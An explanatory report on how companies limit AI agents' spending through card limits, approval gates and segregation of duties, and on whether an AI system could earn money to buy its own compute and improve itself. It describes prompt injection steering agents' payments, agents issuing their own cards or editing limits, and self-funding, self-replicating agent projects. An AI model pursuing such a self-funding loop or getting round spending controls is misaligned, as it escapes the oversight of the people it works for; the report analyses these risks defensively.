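# Limits on an AI system's power to spend a company's money

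## How companies control who may spend their money

Companies have long had rules about which employees may spend money, how much, and with whose agreement. In 2026 many of the same rules began to apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools, including payment tools, to carry out multi-step tasks. Most of these rules are of three kinds. A spending limit is a maximum amount that the payment system enforces. An approval gate holds a payment until a named person approves it. An account restriction governs who owns an account, who can draw on it, whom it can pay, and what money flows into it.

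Companies designed these controls for people, and the versions for agents copy them closely. An AI system that earns revenue, spends it on its own computing power and uses that power to improve itself would be a hard test for these controls. A company's ability to stay in charge of such a system depends partly on how many ordinary financial controls still work when no employee does the buying.

### One purchase, from request to ledger

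Suppose a design team needs ten monitors at $400 each, or $4,000 in all. In a company with separate departments, where a "signature" is usually a click, the purchase goes roughly like this.

| Step | What happens | Who normally signs |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A designer asks for ten monitors and names the budget that will pay | The designer |
| Approval | The head of design checks the need and the budget | The head of design |
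| Order | The purchasing department sends the supplier a purchase order | A buyer in purchasing |
| Delivery check | Someone counts the boxes | The person who receives the goods |
| Invoice check | Accounts staff compare the invoice with the order and the delivery | An accounts clerk, sometimes only if the figures disagree |
| Payment | The finance office releases $4,000 | Someone who neither requested nor approved the purchase |
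| Record | A bookkeeper enters the payment in the ledger; a colleague later compares the ledger with the bank statement | The colleague who makes the comparison |

Once the supplier accepts the order, the company owes $4,000, even though no money has moved. This obligation to pay later is called a commitment, and a control on the bank account alone would miss it. The University of Pennsylvania (1986), in its standard for the payments cycle, therefore asks staff to get authorisation before they buy and to keep records of commitments.

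The invoice check is the other step that provides a lot of protection. In its usual form, which accountants call a three-way match, staff compare the purchase order, the record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice. The University of Texas at El Paso's staff guide, *Three-Way Match Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, allows payment only when all three agree. If nine monitors arrive and the supplier bills for ten, staff hold the invoice. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* requires the end user to sign the receiving report, so the comparison includes a human signature.

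Clemson University's *Procurement Policies and Procedures* sets a less strict rule for small purchases. If the invoice matches the order and is for $2,500 or less, the university notifies the buyer and pays unless the buyer objects within five days. Accepting some risk to reduce paperwork is reasonable when the buyer is a person who reads the notice. If the buyer were an AI agent and only the agent received the notice, nobody would have checked that the goods arrived.

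### Who may approve, and who checks

The head of design signs under a delegation of authority, the written rules for who may approve which spending, and up to what amount. A simple one might let a team leader approve up to $1,000, a department head up to $10,000 and the chief financial officer up to $100,000, with anything larger going to the board. Under these limits, the monitors would need the department head's approval. Spending authority is the right that such rules grant to commit or pay out the company's money.

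The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) traces the idea in US law to the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which requires public companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow "management's general or specific authorization". Specific authorisation is a decision about one transaction, such as the signature approving the monitors. General authorisation is standing permission for a class of transactions, such as a rule that the office manager may reorder paper whenever stock runs low. A payment card with a monthly limit is also a general authorisation. Much of the argument about agents is about how far a company should replace specific authorisation with general authorisation.

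Segregation of duties means dividing a transaction so that no one party can request, approve, pay and record it. In the Center for Audit Quality's example, the person with the key to a supply room should not also keep the inventory records, because that person could take supplies and adjust the count. The Center gives two reasons for the practice: two people are less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone, and they are less likely to make the same mistake. As a hypothetical example of the second reason, if a clerk wrongly passes one invoice in 50 and an independent checker misses one in ten of those, one invoice in 500 is wrongly approved.

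A preventive control stops a wrong payment before money moves, such as a rule that an employee who initiates a payment to a supplier may not also sign the cheque. A detective control finds a wrong payment afterwards, as when a bookkeeper compares the company's cash records with the bank's and notices a withdrawal that nobody entered. Companies need both, though the US Government Accountability Office, in its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to put preventive controls first.

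These controls have known weak points even when no software is involved. Employees can defeat segregation of duties by colluding, and a senior manager can override a control that binds everyone else. Small companies may have too few people to split the work, in which case the widely used COSO framework for internal control lets management choose other safeguards. Some of the new tools for agents are meant for these companies. Mercury, a financial technology company that serves start-ups, advertises that founders can set up budgets and issue cards "without a finance team".

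### Ability, authority and responsibility

Saying that an agent "can" spend $2,000 may mean that it is technically able to make the payment or that the company has authorized it to. Neither determines who is accountable for the payment afterwards.

*Agent cards*, Mercury's help page for the card it designed for agents, distinguishes technical ability, authority and responsibility quite well. The agent is technically able to spend because it can retrieve the card's number, expiry date and security code itself and enter them at a checkout. Its authority comes from people, since only a person can create an agent card or set its limit. The business is responsible for the agent's purchases, as it would be for an employee's on a corporate card. Mercury's fraud dispute process applies if an outside party steals the card details. It does not cover a bad purchase by the company's own agent, although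 the company keeps its ordinary right to dispute a transaction.

Problems arise when an agent is able to spend money it has no authority to spend. For example, a company might give an agent a card with a $2,000 monthly limit and tell it to buy advertising, but set no restriction on merchants. If the agent buys a $900 analytics subscription, the payment system approves the purchase because the card is valid and the amount is under the limit. The company owes the $900 even though the agent had no authority to buy the subscription.

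An assistant's authority to spend can also lapse without any change to its card. Jamison (2026), in *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend*, describes an assistant that is allowed to handle recurring purchases and renews a software subscription that looks routine. The vendor is legitimate and the payment clears, but the contract terms had changed, or the price had passed the threshold for human review, and the system had no rule to hold the renewal. The company may find out only in an audit. Jamison runs Extend, which sells software for managing company spending, so he has an interest in the problem seeming large. His example is still sound, and it involves no fraud or malfunction.

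### What an agent buys and what it costs to run

Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards and spending software, divides an AI agent's spending into two kinds in *How to set spending controls for AI agents*. Transactional spending covers what the agent buys, such as flights, office supplies or software. Operational spending covers what it costs to run the agent, since each step uses tokens (the units of text by which AI providers bill), computing power and other paid services.

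An agent can cost much more to run than it spends on purchases. Ramp cites the investor Jason Calacanis, who said on a podcast that his agents each reached $300 a day in charges from one AI provider while working at 10 to 20% of capacity. This is one man's anecdote, repeated by a company that sells spending controls. At $300 a day, an agent costs $9,000 over a 30-day month. If it also had a card with a $500 monthly limit, that limit would apply to only about 5% of what the agent could cost.

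Companies usually pay the cost of running an agent through a subscription or a metered account with the AI provider. The agent makes no purchase, so there is no card transaction for a limit to block. *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (2026), from the payments news outlet PYMNTS, therefore treats running costs as a separate problem from purchases by agents. But the two can overlap, because Mercury lists "API usage and developer tools" among the things an agent card can pay for, and API usage includes access to AI models. An agent with such a card could, within its limit, buy more of the model access it runs on.

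### What changes when the spender is software

Speed is the most obvious change. An employee who keeps placing a mistaken order will usually notice, or a colleague will, before the twentieth repetition. An agent that repeats a $40 order once a minute spends $57,600 in a day, and over $1.7 million in a 30-day month. A monthly comparison of the ledger with the bank statement works well as a detective control for employees but comes far too late for such an agent, so preventive controls matter more. Payment companies are planning for this pace. Mastercard (2026), announcing a service called Agent Pay for Machines, described agents that could transact with each other continuously and at high speed.

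Delegations of authority are usually written on the assumption that a title such as "the office manager" refers to one person, but a company can start forty copies of an AI agent in an afternoon. If each copy inherits permission to spend $1,000, the company has delegated $40,000, perhaps without anyone deciding to. Copies also weaken segregation of duties, because two copies of the same AI model are likely to misread the same invoice in the same way. In the invented example above, only one bad invoice in 500 got through because the clerk and the checker made their mistakes independently. If the clerk and the checker were copies that always made the same mistakes, the second check would catch nothing and the rate would go back to one in 50.

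An agent also has nothing of its own to lose, such as a salary or savings. An employee who misuses a company card can be fired, made to repay the money or prosecuted, and these risks deter a good deal of misuse that no control would catch. Ramp recommends that each agent have a named human owner who is accountable for its spending, and that an agent without an owner get no budget. This gives the company someone to ask about the spending, but it does not recreate the deterrent, since the owner may not see purchases before they happen.

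The least familiar change is that other people can influence an agent through what it reads. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and its reading material as text, and does not reliably distinguish them. A web page, email or invoice may therefore contain wording that the agent treats as an instruction, a problem that security researchers call prompt injection. False invoices fool people too, but a text that misleads one copy of an agent may mislead every copy that reads it. So a rule that exists only in the agent's instructions is a weak control, and a company has stronger control if a system that the agent cannot alter enforces the rule.

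### How far companies had gone by late 2026

Companies were giving AI agents payment cards before anyone sold cards made for agents. Immad Akhund, Mercury's chief executive, said customers had already been giving agents the company's ordinary virtual cards (card numbers with no physical card), PYMNTS reported when Mercury launched its agent cards in August 2026. The new cards let an agent complete a purchase within limits a person has set, without anyone approving the individual transaction.

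Rival products give agents different spending authority. Ramp issues single-use cards, each for one merchant and one amount, and the agent inherits the approval chain of the employee who issued the card. This is closer to specific authorisation than a card with a monthly limit. In July, Corpay, a business payments company, took the opposite approach by letting approved agents create virtual cards themselves under the company's existing payment controls, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*. Oobit funds its agent cards from a company's holdings of stablecoins, digital tokens with a value tied to a currency, according to The Paypers' *Oobit launches programmable cards for AI agents*.

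Product launches are poor evidence of how much authority companies hand over. A survey is more direct evidence, although it predates all of these cards. *CFOs Push AI Forward but Keep a Hand on the Wheel* (2025), by the outlet's research arm, PYMNTS Intelligence, reports a survey of 60 chief financial officers of US firms with at least $1 billion in revenue, conducted between 23 and 31 October 2025. Some 52% were open to autonomous AI suggesting changes to liquidity (the cash a firm keeps available) or to the timing of payments. Fewer than one in three would let AI reallocate budgets automatically.

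With 60 respondents, 52% is about 31 people. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 13 percentage points, so the true share could be below half. The two questions also differ because a finance chief who accepts a suggestion about payment timing delegates no spending authority, while one who lets AI move budgets delegates a lot. Still, 43% of the same group expected high-impact efficiency gains from AI-driven budget reallocation within twelve months, so some of the reluctance may not last.

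In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) concludes from the token use of businesses in Ramp's data that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. If agents worked around the clock, about 14% of weekly use would fall on Sunday. The actual share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. However, the figures measure what AI costs to run and provide little information about what agents buy. Sunday token use would also have risen despite its falling share if total weekly use grew by more than about 56% over the period.

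## Could an AI system pay for its own computing and improvement?

The businesses in Ramp's data paid for their AI use out of ordinary budgets. An AI agent that funded itself would have to earn that money first. Its largest expense would probably be compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI systems, which comes mostly from specialised chips. In a self-funding loop, an AI system earns money, buys compute with it and uses the compute to earn more or improve further.

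The argument that such a loop could run without people has five premises:

1. The system earns money.
2. It can direct that money, meaning that it chooses what the money pays for.
3. The money buys compute.
4. The compute makes the system better, either at earning or at AI research.
5. No person has to approve any of these steps.

All five conditions have to hold at once, so a company can stop the loop by reliably blocking any one of them. Whether a system can earn enough depends mostly on markets, and whether more compute would improve it is mostly a technical question. Financial controls most directly affect who directs the money and who has to approve its use.

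### The break-even condition

An agent that cannot cover its running costs has nothing left to spend on improvement. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express this as a break-even condition. Over a chosen period, such as a day or a week, the agent funds itself if

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries

Inference is the cost of running the AI model. Tools are the cost of outside services the agent uses, cloud is rent for servers and storage, and transactions are payment fees. Retries are money wasted on failed attempts.

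The paper sorts agents into four levels of independence. At Level 1, a person or company supplies the accounts, the compute and the means of payment, and can stop the agent by withdrawing them. Agents with Mercury or Ramp cards are at this level. An agent reaches Level 2 when it controls its own funds and meets the break-even condition. At Level 3, it can also continue on other servers when one shuts down, and at Level 4, it can also revise its own strategies, tools and code.

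Qu and colleagues cite two figures that allow a rough example. MiniMax, an AI company, reports that its M2.5 model can run for about $1 an hour. The builder of another agent reported on LinkedIn that the agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. Both figures are self-reported and come from different systems. The other costs in this table are invented.

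| Per week | Running all the time | Running half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inference at $1 an hour | $168 | $84 |
| Tools | $12 | $6 |
| Cloud | $10 | $10 |
| Transactions (2% of revenue) | $4 | $4 |
| Retries (10% of inference) | $17 | $8 |
| Total cost | $211 | $112 |
| Revenue | $200 | $200 |
| Left over | –$11 | $88 |

The agent loses $11 a week if it runs all the time. If it could earn the same $200 in half the hours, it would have $88 left over. Qu and colleagues make a similar point to people who think self-funding is too hard. They argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow kind of work, or only some of the time.

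The result depends heavily on which model the agent uses. Jason Calacanis's agents cost him $300 a day each. At that rate, each agent's model charges would come to $2,100 a week, and $200 would cover less than a tenth of that.

The condition is also about averages, but bills are due on particular dates. Suppose the agent that runs all the time has a 50% chance each week of earning $422 and otherwise earns nothing, so it breaks even on average. If it starts with only one week's costs in reserve, there is a one-in-four chance that it earns nothing in its first two weeks and cannot pay the second week's bills.

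### How much agents can earn

The Remote Labor Index is probably the best measure of whether AI agents can do work that people pay for. It is a set of 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, such as floor plans, 3D models and animated advertisements. Human evaluators compare an agent's work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it.

When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Both companies have released stronger models since, so 15.8% may understate what agents could do by late 2026.

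An agent can complete some projects successfully and still lose money. According to *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, a page by Scale Labs, which runs the index jointly with the Center, the median project was worth $200 and the average about $633. An agent that attempted every project and succeeded on 15.8% of them would earn about $32 per attempt if every project paid the median, and about $100 if every project paid the average. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project, and an agent that spent the full $150 each time would lose money in both cases. However, they chose the cap so that most projects would finish below it, and they did not publish the average cost, so these figures are not enough to calculate the real profit or loss. Qu and colleagues complain that benchmarks rarely measure revenue and cost together.

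An agent could do better by choosing its jobs. A $200 job that costs $30 to attempt breaks even at a 15% success rate, while one that costs $150 needs 75%. Early successes on the index were concentrated in a few areas, including audio work, image generation and report writing, so a selective agent might well be profitable even while average results remain poor.

But the agent would also need a way to check whether its work was good enough to bill for. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace the human evaluators, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted only 6.25%. An agent that relied on a judge like this would send out a lot of work that clients would reject.

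The index also leaves out much of what a freelancer does to get paid. Each project comes with a finished brief, and the set excludes work that requires direct contact with a client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that because the tasks in such benchmarks are so self-contained, even high scores would not show that AI could do a whole digital profession. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Brand and Burnham work, later tested AI models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. However, a client may pay nothing for work that is only two-thirds complete. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models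 in a further test, which included newer versions of both leaders, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

A company could make the first premise false by not letting the agent sell on its own, so that a person had to accept every customer or sign every contract. Few companies would want to do this for long, because revenue is often the reason for using the agent. For most companies, controls on the money after the customer has paid are more useful.

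### Agents that had to find their own money

A few projects have made agents pay their own bills, including iLands, a platform that charges agents for the computing power they use. By September 2026, 173 of its agents had gone dormant after their money ran out, according to Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”*, a Swedish article that draws on other outlets' reporting. An agent called Wren offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75. Its log for 29 September showed five days of resources left and no earnings so far. Another agent, Yun, had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20.

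These may be unusually bad cases, since the dormant agents were a tiny share of the more than 89,000 the company counted in early October. But that total does not show how many agents had earned anything, and some may have been too new to have run out of money.

At least one agent has found a customer. In *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, Bronsdon (2026) describes commissioning a piece of writing after he saw a widely shared post about an agent that was emailing people for freelance work. At $1 an hour, his $8 would buy eight hours of running time. But he paid largely out of curiosity about agents that look for work, and that curiosity can fund only a limited number of agents.

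Conway Research makes the most ambitious claims for its open-source software *Automaton*, which it describes as the first AI able to "earn its own existence". Each copy pays for its servers and model access from its own crypto wallet. As the balance falls, the software switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. It can also edit its own code, and every change is logged for its creator to audit. These are all the company's own claims, and the project's documentation gives no earnings figures.

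Its creator, Sigil Wen, said in an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) that thousands of the agents were running, that the server credits he loaded $1,000 at a time were gone within minutes, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents made a profit, arguing that traders do not advertise winning strategies either. That may be his reason, but outsiders cannot tell whether any agent made a profit. The only payments described in the summary went from Wen to the agents.

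Both projects deliberately let agents direct money, which is the second premise. An ordinary company does not have to. It can restrict the account that receives customers' payments so that the agent cannot draw on it, and give the agent a prefunded balance, which is money deposited in advance that the agent cannot overspend. An agent could then bring in $50,000 a month and still have only $500 to spend.

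Developers also have a financial reason to keep control of the money. Qu and colleagues consider several ways to divide earnings between a developer and the copies of an agent, and think shared wallets are likely to come first because the developer profits from them directly. If all the money is in the shared wallet, the developer can also restrain the agents by withdrawing it.

### A simulated fleet that rented its own servers

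Buying compute is easier to demonstrate than earning the money for it. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, software that runs on a rented server, shares openly licensed videos and controls its own funds. Every twelve hours, the software on each server checks its balance and uses fixed rules to decide whether to renew the lease or to rent and fund another server. The researchers ran it against simulated versions of the payment network and the server marketplace. Each server cost EUR 98 for 30 days, or EUR 3.27 a day.

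In the first run, the fleet started with EUR 10,000 and had no income. It grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one expired on day 153. At EUR 3.27 per server per day, EUR 10,000 pays for 3,061 days of server time, enough to run a single server for more than eight years. The fleet used up that time in five months by running many servers at once.

If each copy of an AI agent inherits its own spending permission, the possible loss grows with each copy. In EternalSeedBox, each new server was funded from its parent's balance, so adding servers sped up spending but could not increase the total. A single prefunded balance shared by all copies of an agent would limit total spending in the same way.

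In the second run, the fleet received simulated income and kept about 40 to 80 servers running over 510 days. The software rented 268 servers, of which 190 expired. Dogariu and Pouwelse present this as a test of the mechanism and do not claim that it would be profitable. They are right not to, since they set the income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of the payments. Total income also rose with the number of servers, as though each new server brought its own paying customers. In a real market, a second server offering the same videos might just take customers from the first.

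Storage in the simulated fleet cost EUR 241 per terabyte per month, compared with EUR 20 to 25 from commercial providers. The researchers suggest that some users might pay this much to store content that other services would not carry, but they leave the design of a payment system to later work.

EternalSeedBox also made no improvements. The servers followed the same rules throughout, except for one inherited setting that determined how large a reserve to keep before funding another server. While income continued, servers set to keep smaller reserves multiplied about 50% faster, and those set to keep larger reserves did not survive any better when income paused. The pauses were short, so larger reserves might help more in a harsher market. Still, if a company lets agents pass on their spending rules with small variations, less careful rules may spread without anyone choosing them.

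A company can make the third premise false by restricting whom an agent's account may pay, so that purchases from cloud and AI providers fail. A complete ban would hinder many useful agents, which need some model access to work. A more practical rule would let the agent pay named providers up to the amount its current task requires, and would refer any larger payment to a person.

Suppliers can interrupt the loop too. EternalSeedBox depends on one server marketplace, so a price rise or an outage there would affect the whole fleet. Automaton runs on other companies' models. According to Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Automaton's claims of sovereignty because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic control those models. A supplier can also require customers to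 identify themselves.

### What the compute would have to achieve

The cost of "improvement" varies widely. The cheapest kind is access to a newer model that somebody else has trained. An agent can also rewrite its own instructions and tools, although Qu and colleagues note that such changes often break things that used to work. Training a better model, or doing the research that leads to one, is expensive. Even an agent at Qu and colleagues' Level 4 would not necessarily do this, since that level requires only that it can revise its strategies, tools and code.

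For the loop to grow, each improvement has to bring in more than it costs. The agent with $88 a week left over saves $1,056 in twelve weeks. If it spends this on an improvement that cuts its weekly costs of $112 by a quarter, it saves $28 a week and recovers the money in about 38 weeks. If a better model makes the improvement obsolete after 20 weeks, the agent would have been better off keeping its savings.

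Falling compute prices would help, though perhaps less than one might expect, because they also lower every rival agent's costs, and clients will soon expect to pay less for the same work. Qu and colleagues are right that cheaper models widen the range of jobs on which an agent could break even. But to fund its own improvement, an agent must earn more than its running costs, and competition tends to remove that surplus.

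One objection is that research on the most advanced models costs far more than running an AI system. Recursive, a start-up with about 25 employees, builds AI that does its own research by proposing a change, running an experiment, checking the result and picking the next experiment. The company has committed about $410 million to a single multi-year contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, according to The Next Web's *Recursive is spending two-thirds of its funding on one AWS bill*. Its founder, Richard Socher, expects this to be one of the smallest compute deals Recursive signs in the next few years.

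An agent that earns $200 a week earns $10,400 a year. Paying for Recursive's $410 million contract would take the entire annual revenue of about 39,000 such agents, with nothing left for their own running costs. The contract is small by industry standards. The Next Web calls it "a small line" next to the computing power that AWS has promised OpenAI and Anthropic.

On these figures, a lone agent is very unlikely to work its way up from blog posts to frontier research.

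The objection is weaker against smaller gains. Much of what Recursive's system has produced so far improves efficiency, such as faster programs for AI chips and cheaper ways to train models, and these lower the cost of later computing. It is still unknown whether such gains build on each other quickly enough to pay for themselves, for Recursive or for any agent.

Financial controls are weakest on the fourth premise, because an invoice for compute looks the same whether the agent used it to serve customers or to test a new version of itself. The control that would make this premise false is segregation of duties applied to software: the agent may propose a change to its own model or code, but a person has to approve the change before it goes into service.

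### A system that already has money and compute around it

An AI system that does research inside a large AI company does not have to earn the money itself, although the objection from scale assumes that it must. The company already has revenue from customers and has already bought or leased the compute. The system lacks the authority to decide how much of that compute goes to which work.

Recursive shows on a small scale how this could happen. People raised the money and signed the AWS contract, which is a commitment in the accounting sense. The AI system then picks the next experiment. Each experiment uses computing that the company has already agreed to pay for, so there may be no new payment for a card limit or payment approval to stop.

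The four levels are a poor guide to the risk here because they measure how independent an agent is, and a company also needs to know how much money and compute the agent can direct. A research system that uses $400 million of its company's compute is at Level 1, because the company supplies everything and can take it away, while an agent that covers its own costs of $112 a week from its own wallet is at Level 2.

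This reply to the objection shows that the obstacle to a self-funding loop inside an AI company would be a set of permissions, though not that any company has such a loop. That obstacle is much smaller than $410 million, and the company would have ordinary commercial reasons to relax the permissions. If a research system finishes an experiment every ten minutes, a person approving each one would face 144 requests a day. The company will be tempted to approve a quarterly compute budget instead, which would authorise about 13,000 experiments that nobody has reviewed.

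An approval gate can still make the fifth premise false without covering every experiment, but it has to cover the decisions that would let the loop grow: raising the budget, signing a new supplier contract, using the company's existing compute for a new purpose, or releasing a new version of the system.

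## Spending limits

A budget for an AI system has little effect unless something stops the AI from exceeding it. A payment system can apply a spending limit almost instantly because it only has to compare two amounts and does not need to know what the money is for. For the same reason, it will approve a pointless purchase if the amount is within the limit.

### The kinds of limit

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
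|---|---|---|
| Per payment | The amount of any single payment | $500 |
| Per period | The total for a day, week, month or year | $5,000 a day |
| Lifetime total | Everything the agent ever spends on the card | $20,000 |
| Number of payments | How often the agent can pay within a set time | Three an hour |
| Merchant category | The type of business the agent can pay | Airlines and hotels |
| Expiry date | How long the card accepts new purchases | Until 31 December |

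Companies usually put several limits on one card. Mastercard's *Card Controls* gives the example of a card used to pay a quarterly bill. The company limits the card to one transaction per quarter, so a second charge fails, and also restricts the countries and merchant categories where the card works.

The effect of a monthly limit depends on whether it applies to a calendar month or to a rolling window, such as the last 31 days. Lithic, which provides card-issuing software, offers both in its *Velocity Limit Rules*. Under a calendar-month limit of $50,000, an agent could spend $50,000 in the last ten days of March and the same amount in the first ten days of April. A rolling 31-day limit of $50,000 would allow only half that total over the same 20 days. Lifetime limits also differ in when counting starts. Under Cross River's *Velocity controls*, the total is counted from when the card is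 activated or from when the limit is created. In the second case, a replacement limit would presumably start again from zero.

Companies can also misunderstand default limits. According to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, a new card has a limit of $10,000 on each payment, and a separate limit of $500 a day if the company sets no limits of its own. A company that sets only a monthly limit of $50,000 therefore appears to lose the daily limit, and an agent could then spend the full $50,000 in five payments of $10,000.

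The merchant category is a four-digit code that card networks assign to a business based on what it sells. The code does not identify the item bought, so a card that works only at hotels can pay for a banquet as well as a room.

### A card payment, step by step

Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses issue cards to their agents. Suppose an agent's card has limits of $100 a payment and $1,000 a month, the figures used in Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, and the agent tries to buy a $99 keyboard. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes roughly this sequence:

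1. The agent enters the card details at the checkout, and the card network sends Stripe the amount and the merchant's details.
2. Stripe checks that the company's balance can cover $99, that the card is active, and that the spending controls allow the payment. The payment limit, the monthly total, the merchant category and the country all count here. If the agent has already spent $950 this month, Stripe declines the purchase without consulting the company.
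3. If the payment passes, Stripe can ask the company's own server for a decision. The server can check whether the merchant fits the agent's current task, or whether the agent has made too many payments in the past hour.
4. Stripe sends the decision to the network. If the answer is yes, it sets aside $99 of the company's balance.
5. The merchant collects the money, usually within 24 hours.

The third step is optional. Without it, Stripe approves any payment that it has no reason to decline. A company that uses it must choose in advance whether Stripe approves or declines a payment when the company's server fails to respond within two seconds. For agents, declining is the safer choice, though some legitimate purchases will fail when the server is down.

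The limits no longer apply at the fifth step, capture, when the merchant collects the money. Stripe's *Issuing transactions* explains that "captures for approved authorisations always succeed". Hotels, airlines and car rental companies can collect up to 31 days after approval, so freezing a card does not stop payments that have already been approved. A merchant may also collect more than the approved amount. In one of Stripe's examples, a merchant gets approval for $75 and collects $92, leaving the company to dispute the extra $17.

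Stripe allows recurring charges on expired cards, so an expiry date may not end an agent's subscriptions. A company that wants to end them has to cancel the card.

Period limits depend on a running total, which Stripe warns can take up to 30 seconds to include a payment. This delay rarely matters when a person is shopping, but an agent with a daily limit of $5,000 could spend $15,000 in that time by making a $500 payment every second. Lithic also says that its limits may fail in some edge cases, and refers companies that need exact figures to its separate balance product. A prefunded balance is a useful second limit because Stripe deducts each payment from it on approval.

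### Why the agent should not enforce its own limit

A company could write "never spend more than $500 on one purchase" in the agent's instructions, and the agent would probably comply most of the time. But a spending rule written this way can fail if the agent falls for a prompt injection, misreads a price, or loses track of its total during a long task. A limit shared by twenty copies of the agent is even harder to enforce through instructions, because each copy would need to know what the others had spent.

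A payment system tracks total spending itself and applies the limit regardless of what the agent has concluded. Fireblocks, which provides infrastructure for holding and moving digital assets, warns in its documentation for an agent that pays for online services in stablecoins, "The agent enforces no spending limit of its own". The agent can check that its account holds enough money, but if it does, the agent pays whatever price the merchant quotes unless a policy rule forbids the payment.

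The agent has no private key, the secret code that authorises a transfer, and must ask Fireblocks to sign each payment. Fireblocks checks the request against the company's policy rules before signing. Fireblocks' *x402 Agent* recommends a separate account with a small balance, a limit of about one dollar per payment, an hourly or daily limit, and a list of permitted recipients. The agent's login should allow it to request payments but not edit the rules, and two people should have to approve any rule change.

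According to Fireblocks, these limits hold even if an intruder takes over the computer the agent runs on. This is a vendor's description of its own product, but the reasoning is sound, since the intruder would gain only the agent's ability to request payments. The intruder could still pay permitted recipients up to the limits, so Fireblocks advises keeping the balance small.

Fireblocks also offers checks within the agent's own software, but treats them as secondary. One of them returns a preview of the payment and waits for a second request before signing. The second request doesn't have to come from a person, so this check may catch a mistake but can't replace an approval gate.

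Card limits offer the same protection only if the agent cannot change them. Stripe's software lets a business raise or remove a card's limits at any time, and its guide explains how to let agents create cards. According to The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents*, the payments company Sunrate sells a card programme in which authorised agents create and manage payment instruments within rules the business sets. If an agent can create more cards, a limit on each card is of little use unless another limit covers all of them together. An auditor would therefore check whether the credentials an agent uses to pay also let it issue cards or edit limits.

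### Spending policies that software can apply

Most spending policies are written for people and contain phrases such as "reasonable travel costs". Before a payment system can apply such a policy, somebody has to turn it into exact conditions.

Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* gives an example for accounts that hold ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum network. One rule allows any payment of up to 1 ETH. Another allows up to 2 ETH if the recipient is on an approved list. A payment of 1.5 ETH would therefore pass if it went to an approved supplier, but not if it went to a recipient who isn't on the list. Neither rule limits total spending, so repeated payments of 1 ETH to any recipient could empty the account. A company would need to add a limit on total spending over a set period.

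*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a broader format in which each rule allows an action, denies it or refers it to a person. Its example for a bank's payments agent allows a payment of up to 2,000 if the payee is familiar, the risk score is low, and the identity and sanctions checks are clear. It refers a payment to a person if the payee is new and the amount is 1,000 or more, and denies any payment that fails either check. A separate detector checks for more than three payments in an hour.

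Precise rules can still leave gaps. In the selection of rules that Mavračić prints, a low-risk payment of 5,000 to a familiar payee is too large for the first rule but triggers neither of the others. A low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee also matches no rule. The outcome then depends on the software's default, which should be to refuse the payment. A payment to a high-risk payee who is also on a sanctions list matches two rules, so the policy also needs an order of priority.

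Mavračić's policy card "sits with the agent", which reads the card and checks its own actions against it. He also describes gateways that apply the rules from outside the agent. The card gives much stronger protection when a gateway applies it, because an agent that misunderstands the policy will also misjudge whether it has complied.

### The largest possible loss

Limits let a company calculate the most it could lose before anyone notices a problem. Suppose an agent's card allows $500 a payment, $5,000 a day and $50,000 a month. The agent reaches the daily limit after ten payments and the monthly limit after ten days. If the company gives twenty agents cards with the same rules, it can lose twenty times as much:

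| Time until someone notices | One agent | Twenty agents | Twenty agents with a company-wide limit of $120,000 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $5,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 days | $15,000 | $300,000 | $120,000 |
| 10 days | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $120,000 |
| 30 days | $50,000 | $1,000,000 | $120,000 |

The figures assume that all the payments fall in one calendar month and that merchants collect only the approved amounts. The $500 limit does not reduce the maximum loss, and only means that losing $1 million would take 2,000 payments.

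Under the simple delegation of authority described earlier, spending $1 million would need the board's approval. But a manager who copied one agent's card settings nineteen times would give the twenty agents a combined limit of $1 million, ten times the chief financial officer's $100,000 authority, though each limit would look reasonable on its own.

A company-wide limit fixes this by counting all the agents' payments together. Card providers already offer versions of it. Lithic can apply a $500 daily limit to each card or to all the cards on an account combined. Stripe can limit a cardholder's total across all of that person's cards, and Marqeta, another card-issuing company, can apply a limit to all users in a programme.

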